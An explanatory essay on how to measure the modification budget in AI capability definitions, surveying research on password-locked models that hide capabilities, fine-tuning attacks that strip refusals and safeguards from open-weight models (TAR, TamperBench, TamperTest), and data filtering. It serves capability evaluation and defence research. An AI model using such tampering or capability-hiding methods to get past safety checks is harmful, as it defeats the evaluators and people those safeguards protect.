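# Choosing the units and size of the modification budget in definitions of AI capability

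## What a modification budget is and why a capability definition needs one

A large language model is a neural network that produces text, and its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training. Developers and governments test these models for capabilities, including dangerous ones such as writing malware, partly to decide how to release them. The version they test is rarely the last one people use. Users write better prompts, customers train the model further on their own data, and anyone who has the weights can alter them. A modification budget is the maximum amount of change, in stated units, that a capability definition allows to a model before it is tested.

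An experiment with math problems shows why a capability definition needs a modification budget. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) gave grade-school word problems to three open models that had completed only the first stage of training. The models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of them. The researchers then looked for short computer programs that would improve each model's performance, where a program could contain a prompt, some training examples or a set of extra weights. For the largest model, Olmo3-32B, a program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised accuracy to 72.2%. A program that small can't hold a course in arithmetic, so most of what the model needed must already have been in its weights, yet a tester who ran it unmodified would have reported a weak model.

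Refusals raise the same puzzle with more at stake. Refusal training makes a model decline harmful requests but leaves the underlying knowledge in the weights, so a model can fail a test for a dangerous skill that it still has in some sense. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied how further training changes small networks whose skills they knew. They built a skill into some of these networks by hand, such as counting how often one symbol occurs in a string, and then trained the network to count a different symbol. Further training rarely destroyed the original mechanism and usually added a "wrapper", a small, localised transformation on top of it. The original skill came back when the researchers pruned a few weights or briefly trained the network on the old task. These are toy systems, with some support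 from a model trained on children's stories. They show that the mechanism behind a behaviour can remain after the behaviour disappears, so it is a real question whether a model that gains a capability through further training already had it.

### Ways of changing a model

Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, and elicitation methods differ in what they change. Prompting changes only the model's input, not its weights. A user may rephrase the request, add instructions or put solved examples before the question. *Prompt Engineering or Fine-Tuning* (2023), a comparison on programming tasks, notes that prompting needs no labelled dataset, while fine-tuning can perform better but requires more data and resources.

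Fine-tuning changes a trained model's weights by training it further. In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer supplies example inputs paired with the desired outputs. The training software takes a batch of these pairs, measures how improbable the model makes the desired outputs, and shifts the weights slightly to make them more probable. Each update is one gradient step.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added low-rank matrices, typically less than 1% of the model's size. It restricts which parameters training can change, and it works with any source of training signal.

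In reinforcement-learning (RL) fine-tuning, the model makes complete attempts at a task, called rollouts. A grader scores them, and training makes the model more likely to produce attempts like the better ones, so nobody has to supply the desired outputs. The grader may be a program that checks answers or a second model trained to predict human preferences. A person with access to the weights can also edit them directly, for example by deleting the part of the network that produces refusals.

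### The definition and its two limits

Let M be the model, T a task with a way of scoring answers, and τ the score that counts as success. Let A be the set of allowed modifications, m(M) the model after modification m, and c(m) the cost of m in the chosen unit. Then:

*M has capability T at budget B if some m in A has c(m) ≤ B and score(m(M), T) ≥ τ.*

In words, the model has the capability at that budget if at least one allowed change, costing no more than the budget, lifts its score to the threshold. The elicitation cost is the smallest cost that will do:

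*E(M, T) = min { c(m) : m in A and score(m(M), T) ≥ τ }.*

A model M has capability T at budget B exactly when its elicitation cost, E(M, T), is at most B. If no allowed change works, the elicitation cost is infinite. The score threshold matters as much as the budget. Olmo3-32B reached 72.2% with a 545-byte program, but the program that Vergara-Browne and colleagues report for 78.4% was 151 kilobytes, and much longer programs added little.

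Their own definition has the same form, with the budget measured in bits. A model is "(b, δ)-adaptable" to a task if a program of at most b bits, given access to the weights, reaches score δ. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper on OpenAI's code-writing model Codex, set a budget without giving a number. It counted a model as capable of a task if people could get it to perform the task by prompting, by fine-tuning on much less data than pre-training used, or by "model surgery". The researchers needed a definition because Codex wrote worse code when its prompt contained subtle bugs, and to call this misalignment they had to show that the model could have done better. Their definition also requires that the technique draw on latent capabilities and add no new ones. This assumes we can already tell the two apart, which is what a definition should help us do.

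If the modification budget B is zero, the definition describes only the model's behaviour as shipped. Under that definition, Olmo3-32B is bad at school maths, and a model that refuses every question about a pathogen has no capability in that area, whatever its weights contain. Even a zero budget needs a convention for which prompt and sampling method to use, because every test requires both and scores depend on both.

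At the other end, B is large enough to train a model from scratch. Pre-training, the long first phase in which a network learns from a huge body of text, is itself a modification of a network with random weights. A budget that covers it gives the random network every capability of the finished model, and does the same for almost any large network. At smaller budgets, Vergara-Browne and colleagues found a wide gap between random and pre-trained networks. They applied the same adaptation methods to the 7-billion-parameter Olmo3 with each kind of weights, and the best maths scores were 1.1% for the random network and 67.6% for the pre-trained one. On a test of instruction following, the scores were 26.6% and 68.5%. The random network had learned nothing beforehand, so its 26.6% must come from the budget or from a lenient test. The budget needed to train from scratch is therefore a ceiling on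 B, since anyone who has that much doesn't need M.

The "almost" allows for limits set by a model's architecture. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) claims to prove that no amount of fine-tuning can extend a model's reliable reasoning beyond a depth fixed by its architecture. If the proof holds, there are some capabilities that no modification budget, however large, can elicit from a given architecture.

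One way to divide the credit is to compare the length of the shortest program that does the task without the model to the length of the shortest program that does it with the model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues call the difference the information the model contains about the task. They note that this is useful for safety, because releasing the weights would not make the task easier if the difference is small. But nobody can estimate the first length well, because that would mean finding the shortest program that does the task without any pre-trained model.

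Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, approach the same problem from the side of training. Fine-tuning may elicit a latent capability or teach a new one, and both can start from the same score, since a latent capability and an absent one look alike in a plain test. The difference matters for safety because a person with few resources may be able to elicit what is latent, while teaching faces a higher and more predictable barrier. Their measure follows training one example at a time. Before each update the researcher records the current model's prediction loss on the next label, subtracts the finished model's average loss on fresh data, and adds up the differences:

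*EDL = Σ [ loss of the current model on example i − test loss of the final model ].*

The sum measures, in bits, how much predictive information training moved from the data into the weights. Random labels give a sum near zero because they don't help predict new data. The measure depends on the training algorithm and describes one training run, so it does not give the minimum that another run would have needed. A budget definition does not have to draw a line between eliciting a capability and teaching it. It records how much modification was needed, which will normally be a large amount if someone had to teach the capability.

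The size of the modification budget can also affect how models rank, since one model can lead at a small budget and trail at a large one. The same can happen with run-time computation. *LLM Capability Limits* (Liu, 2026), a student preprint, defines the set of behaviours that a system can realise using at most an amount s of run-time computation. A newer system may have the wider range of behaviours in the long run, as s grows, and still do worse than its predecessor at a particular s.

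### Operations, units and size

Anyone who sets a modification budget has to decide which operations to allow, what unit to count them in, and how large the budget should be. People often argue about the size while disagreeing about the operations and the unit.

The list of permitted operations can by itself determine whether a model is judged capable. Chen and colleagues (2025) allowed only a model's output layer to be retrained, and concluded that reasoning tasks need more than superficial knowledge. Vergara-Browne and colleagues compared this method with prompting, training on a few examples and LoRA, and found that it gave neither short programs nor high accuracy on grade-school maths. The low scores were due to the restriction at least as much as to the model.

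The same change can differ in size by orders of magnitude depending on the unit used to measure it. SmolLM3, the smallest model in the study, has about 3 billion parameters. A record of how fine-tuning changed it, compressed to one bit per parameter, takes about 3 billion bits. The largest training set takes about 30 million bits, and anyone who has it can rerun the training. The modification is therefore about a hundred times larger when measured as a change to the weights than when measured as data. Program length also leaves out the work of finding the program, so a prompt has the same length whether a skilled team spent months finding it or someone typed it by luck.

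Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no principled way to single out one pair of budget size and score as "superficial", so they publish whole curves. This is reasonable for science, but a developer who must decide whether to release a model needs a point on the curve. The developer has to choose that point based on who might modify the model and with what means, which the curve doesn't show.

### Why tests give only upper bounds

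A successful test shows that the elicitation cost is at most what the testers spent, because the definition requires only one allowed modification to work. A failed test shows much less, because it gives little evidence about modifications the testers didn't try. They may have picked poor training data, stopped too early or missed a prompt that someone else will find later.

*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) states the asymmetry in terms of work, treating acquiring a capability as a task whose output is a model state that meets a set requirement. One successful run puts an upper bound on the least work needed, but a lower bound requires a claim about every successful run. For program length, the obstacle is mathematical because the shortest adequate program is uncomputable. Vergara-Browne and colleagues therefore present all their curves as upper bounds, since shorter programs may exist.

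If skilled testers vary their methods, spend the full budget and still fail to elicit a capability, it becomes less likely that a small modification would elicit it. But low-effort testing can overestimate how much modification is needed, which makes a model look safer than it is. For a fixed model, the smallest modification known to work can only shrink as methods improve.

### Harding and Sharadin's account

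Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, base another definition on a standard idea in the philosophy of ability, that a person can do something if she would succeed were she to try. They say a model has a capability to do X when it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". They use the word in a minimal sense, in which an output counts as an attempt at X when the best explanation for it is that it is directed at X. A tester can check this by changing the input. If a model is attempting addition, its answer should change when one of the numbers changes and stay the same when "plus" replaces the plus sign. The model has the capability if its attempts reliably succeed under at least one set of background conditions, such as a prompt and a sampling method.

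The clause about trying excludes coincidence. If we tell a model to answer 57 to every question, its correct answer to 23 + 34 is not evidence that it can do arithmetic. A budget definition needs the same protection because a modification can supply the answers. Fine-tuning on the test questions, for example, would raise the score without giving the model any general skill. The score of m(M) should therefore come from questions that the modification did not supply.

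Refusal fits the account fairly well. Harding and Sharadin argue that training on human preferences mostly makes a model less likely to attempt harmful tasks, and that it does about as well as before when it does attempt them. Their hard case is a hypothetical model that no prompt can get to attempt the task. It seems natural to say that this model has lost the ability, although "if it tried, it would succeed" may still be true. They mention a possible amendment that counts only actions practically available to the model. A modification budget largely removes the difficulty, because the model lacks the capability when the budget allows only prompts and has it when the budget allows a few gradient steps, if those are enough to restore it.

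Harding and Sharadin's account is much less definite about which changes are allowed. They identify a model by its architecture and weights, so a fine-tuned model is strictly speaking a different model, and its success is indirect evidence about the original. They accept such evidence if the fine-tuning used very little compute relative to the original training. They also suggest that the compute needed might measure how hard a capability is to elicit, but they leave that idea to future work. They don't settle how little compute counts as "very little" or whether compute is the right thing to count. They also set no limit on prompts, so a prompt that nobody is likely to find supports a capability claim as well as one that any user would type. This is too generous if the question is what a particular person could get out of the model.

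### Three kinds of access

Access determines which operations belong on the list. A prompt-only user can send text to a model but cannot change its weights. Harding and Sharadin observe that in a commercial web application, the user controls only one background condition, the prompting strategy. The provider sets the others, often including input and output filters. A fine-tuning customer trains a model through its provider's service without receiving the weights, so the provider runs the training and can inspect the data or refuse the job. A weight holder has the weights, through open release or theft, and can change them without needing anyone's approval.

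A fine-tuning customer can also write prompts, and a weight holder can do everything that a customer can. For a fixed model, task and unit, this gives an ordering:

*E(weight holder) ≤ E(fine-tuning customer) ≤ E(prompt-only user).*

The budget needed to elicit a capability can differ enormously between kinds of access. If no prompt overcomes a model's refusals, no budget is enough for a user who can only prompt it, while someone who holds the weights may need only a few gradient steps. But the kind of access doesn't determine how large the budget should be. A hobbyist and an intelligence service can hold the same weights but have very different resources, and Google DeepMind has called the right amount of elicitation an open question.

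## Training examples and gradient steps

Anyone who fine-tunes a model can say how many training examples they used and how many gradient steps they took, so published work often states its modification budget in one of these units. In supervised fine-tuning an example is one input-output pair, and in training on plain text it is a stretch of text up to some fixed length. Each gradient step uses one batch of examples, so for S steps with batch size b on n distinct examples:

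*examples seen = S × b*

*passes over the data = (S × b) ÷ n*

The same number of gradient steps can cover different numbers of examples, depending on the batch size. In *TokenBuncher*, Feng, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained models on 4,000 harmful requests with answers, going through the set twice in batches of 16, which makes 8,000 examples in 500 steps. In *TamperTest*, Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026) also trained for 500 steps but used batches of 8, so their models saw 4,000 examples. An example count is also ambiguous unless it is clear whether repeats are included. The *TokenBuncher* budget is 4,000 examples without repeats and 8,000 with them.

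### Recovering a hidden capability from a few examples

To learn how many examples it takes to bring back a hidden capability, researchers need a model that certainly has one. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built such models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They took pre-trained models of about 7 billion parameters and trained them to answer like a strong model when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker one otherwise. A password-locked model looks weak in ordinary tests, but the researchers could measure how well it can do by including the password. They then fine-tuned the locked models without using the password and checked how much of the gap between locked and unlocked performance closed.

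The tasks were writing code, solving competition maths problems, explaining bugs in code and answering multiple-choice exam questions. On the tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. The exam questions needed a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a whole program gives the model more information than a multiple-choice answer does, and is harder to memorise.

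The results were worse when the demonstrations came from a weaker model, Llama-7B. The locked models then performed better than Llama-7B but often far worse than they did with the password, and adding more demonstrations didn't close the gap. Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous knowledge by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude, and Greenblatt and colleagues say their result weakens the evidence from such a test.

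Correct demonstrations can also fail to restore a model's full performance. On the bug-explanation task, models trained on correct reference explanations stayed well below the password level, while training on the strong model's own explanations brought them very close to that level. The likely reason is that the locked model couldn't imitate the reference explanations well, so an example's quality depends partly on the model that learns from it.

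The demonstrations didn't have to cover everything the lock covered. For maths, 512 examples from one branch or difficulty level unlocked the rest as well as a mixed sample did. For exam questions, transfer varied by subject. Examples from a field outside the locked ones were not very effective. When the researchers had no good demonstrations but could grade the model's answers, RL fine-tuning still often recovered most of the performance if the locked model's own attempts were good enough to start from.

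These counts are probably lower than they would be for a naturally hidden capability. Greenblatt and colleagues applied the lock by fine-tuning, which Jain and colleagues found often leaves the original mechanism in place. To check this, Greenblatt's team trained some very small networks in the locked state from the start, on a toy task. These networks needed two to four times as many examples to unlock, which was still a small number. The team had also trained the strong behaviour for exactly the tasks they tested, so it may have been easier to reach than a skill that a model learned incidentally. The study shows how low the number can go, but it dates from 2024 and used models that were small even then, so we can't infer the number for a current system from it.

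The number of training examples doesn't reflect their quality, length or variety, or how many times the model trains on them. Four demonstrations from GPT-4 were more effective than hundreds from Llama-7B. A multiple-choice answer and a full program each count as one example, although the program contains many more tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) and training adjusts the model on each of them. A thousand near-copies of one example count as a thousand examples. Greenblatt and colleagues got their best results by training on the same few demonstrations many times, so even a budget of one example may allow a fairly long training run.

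A small number of examples is still informative. Four examples, like the 545-byte program for school maths, contain too little information to teach the skill, so it must already have been in the weights.

### Claims of resistance to thousands of steps

Researchers who build safeguards into a model's weights usually report tamper resistance in gradient steps. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, reported resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps. Their method, TAR, rehearses the attack during training. In each of 750 rounds, the training software fine-tunes the current model on hazardous text for 64 steps, as an attacker would. It then goes back to the weights from before the attack and adjusts them so that the same attack would achieve less. With θ for the weights, the software looks for the θ that minimises

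*4 × E[ L_TR(attack(θ)) ] + L_retain(θ)*

Here E is the average over simulated attacks. L_TR is low when the attacked model's predictions of what comes next in hazardous text are still uncertain, and L_retain is low when the model works as before on harmless text. The researchers first tried an L_TR that rewarded a high error for the attacker, but the model learned to make the error rise sharply during the first few attack steps, and the attacker then recovered quickly. Rewarding uncertainty instead held the attacker back for all 64 steps.

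Tamirisa and colleagues then attacked the protected model in 28 ways, for 1,000 steps by default and 5,000 in some cases. They tested the results with multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, where guessing gives 25%. The unprotected model scored 70.5%. After the attacks, the TAR model averaged 31.3%, while models with four other safeguards averaged between 57% and 60%. TAR also lowered the model's general knowledge score from 67.3% to 54.9%.

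TAR did not withstand the two attacks that used parameter-efficient fine-tuning, the family of methods that includes LoRA. For a modification budget, these failures matter more than the average, because one successful modification is enough, whatever happened in the other 26 attacks. If LoRA-style training is allowed, eliciting the capability from this model takes at most 5,000 steps, the length of the longest attacks. The researchers had also added some attacks to the suite after those attacks broke earlier versions of TAR. That is a sensible way to build a defence, but it means the final version had partly been fitted to its own test.

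According to a 2025 review by Stephen Casper and colleagues, papers on tampering defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but the best defences withstand only several hundred when other groups attack them. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites this review. Casper also worked on TamperBench, so the two works are not independent.

### How the training recipe changes the count

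A gap of that size doesn't require any dishonesty, because a step has no fixed size. The learning rate is the setting that determines how far each step moves the weights. The most common optimisers rescale each update so that a single weight moves by roughly the learning rate at most. Over a run of S steps with learning rates η₁ to η_S, this gives a rough limit:

*distance moved by one weight ≲ η₁ + η₂ + … + η_S*

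Feng and colleagues ran their 500-step attack on one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, at three learning rates, the largest 50 times the smallest. By the rough limit above, 500 steps at the largest rate can move a weight about as far as 25,000 steps at the smallest. The results were very different, although the data and the number of steps were the same each time.

| Learning rate | Unsafe answers to harmful requests | Grade-school maths | Expert questions with malicious wording |
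|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 7.8% | 89.4% | 15.0% |
| Smallest | 22.8% | 87.6% | 30.4% |
| 10 times larger | 38.3% | 33.2% | 52.1% |
| 50 times larger | 44.0% | 49.4% | 11.8% |

The last column shows how well the model answers questions that need specialist knowledge when the request is openly malicious. If 50% counts as success, the model has the capability at 500 steps, since the middle learning rate reaches 52.1%. A tester who tried only the smallest or the largest rate would have reported that it doesn't. Two laboratories can therefore report their results correctly and still disagree about whether the same defence survives 500 steps.

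Batch size also changes the number of steps. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (Marosi and Antal, 2026) measured this effect in small chess models that had never been trained on how to respond to check. The study gave them that training in batches of different sizes and measured how much each model needed to reach a fixed level. Among runs of at least 25 steps, a batch a quarter of the size needed 1.1 to 1.65 times as many tokens, but 4.3 to 6.6 times as many steps. The amount of data needed was therefore fairly stable, while the number of steps mostly reflected how the data was divided into batches. These models had at most 64 million parameters and were learning chess, so the exact ratios may not carry over to a large language model that is losing its refusals. But for any model, a quarter of the batch size means four times as many steps for the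 same data.

A limit on steps alone is therefore easy to get around, because someone limited to 500 steps can use larger batches and train on far more data in each step. The chess experiments use sequences of 2,048 tokens and a standard batch of 64 sequences, so 500 steps cover about 65 million tokens. With Dahlgren and Muhamed's settings, 500 steps cover at most about 8 million tokens.

The remaining cause is that an outsider can keep trying attack recipes until one works. The builders of a defence normally test it against a fixed list of recipes, each with its own learning rate, batch size and data. If a safeguard withstands 95% of all possible recipes, someone who tries 40 at random has a chance of 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%, of finding one that breaks it. Automated search should do better, since it uses earlier trials to choose later ones. The outsider then reports only the steps in the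 successful run. If each of the 40 runs took 500 steps, the whole search took 20,000. Anyone setting a budget to describe what an adversary must do has to specify which of these two figures it limits.

### TamperBench and TamperTest

TamperBench makes this search a standard part of the test. Hossain and colleagues ran nine tampering attacks on each of 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters, including five versions of Llama 3 with added defences. Six of the attacks fine-tune the model on harmful material, two fine-tune it on harmless material, and one leaves the weights alone and disturbs the model's internal activity while it runs. Software ran 40 trials with different settings for each pair of model and attack, for a total of 7,560 trials.

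From each set of 40 trials, the researchers kept the one that produced the most harmful model among those whose score on a general knowledge test had dropped by no more than a tenth. They needed this limit because tampering can damage a model so badly that it is little use to an attacker, even if it complies with every request. Without the limit, the most "harmful" version of Qwen3-8B scored 18% on the knowledge test, down from 59%.

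The harmfulness score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how fully and convincingly a model answers harmful requests. Each of the 21 models scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. The undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. Most of the added defences made little difference. Llama 3 reached 0.87 with a defence called CRL and 0.88 without it. Another defence, TAR, lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, but the model with TAR had already lost more than half of its score on the knowledge test before any attack. Even fine-tuning on harmless data made models more willing to answer harmful requests. In a smaller trial, Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93 after LoRA training with 64 harmful examples, so larger models did not appear to be safer.

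These results don't directly refute the 5,000-step claim for TAR, because TamperBench tests whether models still refuse harmful requests, while the claim concerns hazardous knowledge. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported only a modest gain on refusals. After their attacks, harmful prompts succeeded 72.5% of the time on the ordinary model and between 62% and 64% of the time on the TAR model (the paper gives both figures).

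Hossain and colleagues also tested defences against a deliberately weak attack, with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful data. At a batch size of 16, 64 steps would include about 20 harmful examples. Against this attack, a tuned version of the defence Booster reduced Qwen3-8B's harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, every version of the two defences in this comparison let harmfulness rise to at least 0.82. Whether Booster works therefore depends on the budget, and researchers who tested it only against the weak attack could honestly report success.

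Because TamperBench reports the worst outcome it can find, its main scores do not give the smallest number of steps that would do the damage. TamperTest is closer to that question, since it follows a model through the attack. Dahlgren and Muhamed point out that a model which stays safe for 400 steps and then collapses is more resistant than one that fails at step 50, though both may look the same at the end. They measure safety and capability every 100 steps and combine them in the tamper resistance integral:

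*TRI = ∫₀ᵀ Safety(t) × Capability(t) dt*

T is the total number of steps, here 500. Safety is the share of biosecurity questions that the model gets wrong, and capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. The published scores are all below 1, so the integral must have been divided by T to give an average over the run. A model whose capability stays at 0.6 and whose safety drops from 0.75 to 0.3 when it fails would score about 0.40 if it failed at step 400 and about 0.21 if it failed at step 50. Multiplying the two measures at each moment prevents a model from getting credit for being safe early in the run and capable later.

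Dahlgren and Muhamed tested eleven models, and the scores ran from 0.358 for Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini down to 0.145 for Llama 3 with TAR. The scores are hard to interpret because a model that never knew any biology counts as safe. If all the questions have four options, a model that guesses at random would score 0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.19, which is higher than TAR's score. The TAR model got about 8% of the biosecurity questions right, and 14% on the general tests. Both figures are well below the 25% that guessing would give on four-option questions, so the model probably wasn't giving answers in the form the scoring software expects. Hossain and colleagues found that this caused part of TAR's loss on their own knowledge test.

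The integral also depends on the recipe. When Dahlgren and Muhamed halved the batch size for one Llama model, its score moved from 0.314 to 0.292. They consider this change small compared with the differences between models, and it is small compared with the gap between the top and bottom of the ranking. But the best of the three defended models beat the undefended Llama 3.1 by only 0.005, so the ranking doesn't show whether that defence helps. For a modification budget, the curve is more useful than the integral because it shows roughly when safety first falls below an acceptable level under that recipe, while the integral combines the whole run into one number.

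### When each unit is useful

A limit on examples makes sense when someone can enforce it. A company that fine-tunes its model for customers receives their data, so it can cap the number of examples. It can also control the number of passes and the learning rate. Testers who want to know what such a customer could achieve should use the full allowance, with the best demonstrations they can get, and try every setting the service offers. The limit may not give much protection by itself. A cap of 512 examples would have stopped none of the successful recoveries by Greenblatt and colleagues, and 64 were enough to undo the refusals of a 70-billion-parameter model. Someone who holds the weights faces no cap, although they may still struggle to find good examples.

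A budget measured in examples should specify at least the number of distinct examples, their length, their source and how many times the model may train on them.

Gradient steps are a useful unit only when the rest of the training recipe is fixed. With the same data, batch size, learning rate, optimiser and set of trainable weights, a researcher can fairly compare a safeguard that lasted 300 steps with one that lasted 100. The ranking could reverse under a different recipe, as TAR's failure against parameter-efficient training suggests. A number of steps means very little as a limit on an adversary, who chooses the batch size and learning rate and can start again as often as they like.

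## Access to domain data

How many examples someone trains on and what material they can obtain are separate limits. A chemistry student and a national laboratory can both collect 10,000 documents about industrial chemistry, but not the same 10,000. Domain data is the binding constraint when more compute or more labour doesn't help without it. Let best(D, C) be the highest score that a model can reach after training on material D with compute C, and let τ be the score that counts as success. Data is binding when

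*best(D, C′) < τ for every amount of compute C′ the actor could afford, and*

*best(D′, C) ≥ τ for some larger or better collection D′.*

Greenblatt's password-locked models are a small example, because better demonstrations helped where additional weak ones did not.

### Removing refusals and restoring missing knowledge

How much domain data matters depends on why the model fails. If the cause is refusal training, new data only has to disrupt the refusals, which Hossain and colleagues did even with harmless text. Data filtering removes hazardous material before training, so the model never learns it, and someone who wants the capability has to supply the missing knowledge.

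In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested two kinds of safeguard by fine-tuning models on generic text from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Some models had been trained on filtered data. Others had circuit breaking, a method applied after training that scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous text. Circuit breaking soon stopped working, but the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology did not improve.

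Practice at taking tests didn't help much either. The researchers trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents, after removing any that might teach biology research. Both models gained about two percentage points on a biology test, so the gap between them stayed at roughly ten points.

The contrast is less clear for other kinds of harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a review that shares authors with *Deep Ignorance*, concludes that filtering gives durable protection when it covers a whole field of science or engineering. Filtering does not give durable protection for niche scientific topics or for propensities, such as toxic language or compliance with harmful requests. A likely reason is that being rude takes no precise knowledge, while a technical fact may appear in only a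 few documents. The review also cites an unsuccessful attempt to filter the training data of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. Developers often publish too little about their filters for outsiders to explain such differences.

### The Deep Ignorance experiments

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text about dual-use biology. Their strong filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178. This removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training phase and 9.4% in a shorter final phase with more scientific text. In a milder version, a small classifier was applied to the flagged documents in the final phase, and about half of them were kept.

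They measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of fairly harmless knowledge related to biological weapons. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on this test, so they made two stricter versions. One leaves out questions that three other models answered correctly without seeing the question. The other hides the answer options and checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability. Random guessing scores 25% on both.

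| Training data | Stricter multiple choice | Options hidden | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Milder filter in the final phase | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

The filtered models scored close to chance when the options were hidden, and their general knowledge hardly declined. But the unfiltered model was not very capable either, so an attacker had only about 8 to 12 points to regain.

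The researchers then fine-tuned the models on two passes through 24,453 scientific papers about biothreat topics, a total of 305 million tokens in nearly 10,000 steps. They report that the filtered models substantially resisted the fine-tuning for the whole run, and withstood more than ten times as much of it as the best safeguards added after training.

This test was severe in one respect, because the collection includes papers that the makers of WMDP-Bio used to write its questions, so the attacker's material matched the benchmark unusually well. It was mild in other respects. The run took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and the researchers say that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They also note that other attacks might work better, and that they tested only small text models with multiple-choice questions.

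The experiment doesn't show that data was the limiting factor. To show that, the researchers would have had to train for much longer on the same papers without success, and then succeed with better papers. They expect high-quality data to become a key bottleneck, and note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. They add that nobody understands well how the effort put into a dataset affects the results of training on it.

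Filtering also gives little protection if someone can put the missing knowledge in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well on them when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no model withstood fine-tuning combined with the abstract. This may matter little for a single fact, since a person who has the abstract can read it. A model that can combine many such documents would be more useful to that person. A limit on data should therefore cover text in prompts as well as training text.

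### How much data restores a filtered domain

*Deep Ignorance* reports what could not be achieved with a fixed amount of data. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) measured how much data a filtered model needs to catch up completely. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

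The filter worked on individual tokens because medical terms are scattered through ordinary text. Only about 23% of the documents in the corpus contained no medical tokens. The strictest version replaced every medical token with a blank marker. At 1.8 billion parameters, the resulting model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 7,000 times less compute. Filtering whole documents instead gave a factor of about 30. When asked how adults get botulism, one model trained with token filtering answered that bullying and social media cause it.

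Rathi and Radford then fine-tuned the filtered models on published medical papers until they predicted medical text as well as the unfiltered model. They did the same with a model that had learned medicine and then gone through unlearning, which is training meant to erase specific knowledge. At the largest size, the model with the strictest filter needed 13 times as many tokens as the unlearned model. But Marosi and Antal put the amounts at less than 0.2% of the pre-training tokens, and the share fell as the models grew.

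The chess experiments by Marosi and Antal help to explain why so little data is enough. A language model learns by predicting each next token in a text. Marosi and Antal left the text intact but excluded chosen predictions from training. The chess models could read the moves that players made in reply to check, but training never corrected their predictions of those moves. The same method withheld skills in the board game Othello, molecular notation, nested brackets and web text. The researchers later restored the excluded predictions and counted the tokens that each model needed to reach a fixed level of skill:

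*relative cost = tokens needed after the data return ÷ tokens that a new model of the same size needs*

For the most advanced checkpoint of each chess run, the relative modification budget was between 0.10% and 0.78%, or between 3.1% and 7.5% including 50 preparatory steps that contained none of the returned data. Most of the skill had come from the rest of the training. Even models trained only on games without checks did well in positions with a check. They ranked the move actually played first among the legal replies in 65% to 68% of games, compared with 68% to 71% for fully trained models.

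A model with more training might learn anything faster. To test this, Marosi and Antal created a control rule by applying one fixed permutation to the move labels, so that the correct answer to each check became a different, arbitrary move. For new models, the number of tokens needed to learn the true rule and the permuted rule differed by at most 6%. The partly trained models needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens for the permuted rule as for the true rule. Much of the saving was therefore specific to real chess.

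The relative cost also fell as the models improved. Marosi and Antal's results for models that had made enough general progress follow roughly this relation:

*relative cost ≈ c × 10^(−r × s)*

Here s is the surplus, the amount by which a model that had all the data, at the same stage of general progress, exceeds the required level of skill. It is measured in log-odds, where going from 50% to 73% is one unit. The cost at zero surplus, c, was between 24% and 38%. The rate r was 1.12 in chess, 0.91 in web text and 0.59 in molecular notation, so each unit of surplus cut the cost about tenfold in chess and web text and fourfold in molecular notation.

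An ordinary test of the withheld skill barely predicts how much data a model will need. Marosi and Antal compared pairs of models that all scored near the bottom on this test. The test score correctly predicted which model would need more data in 53% of pairs, little better than chance, while the log-odds measure did so in 85%.

The largest experiment involved Rust, a programming language. Marosi and Antal trained a 7-billion-parameter model on text with only 3% of the usual amount of Rust. The model predicted Rust-specific terms with 52% accuracy, against 76% for a model at the same stage of training on unfiltered text. When they continued its training on the unfiltered text, it closed half of that gap, reaching 64%, with 2.1% of the tokens that the unfiltered model had needed to reach 64% from scratch.

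The model also got better at writing Rust programs. At first, 18% of its attempts at 212 tasks compiled, compared with 45% for the unfiltered model. After further training equal to 13% of its original training tokens, the figures were 37% and 41%. A program that compiles may still be wrong, and the model had already been trained on a little Rust. Even so, the result suggests that the pattern from the small chess models extends to a practical skill in a much larger model.

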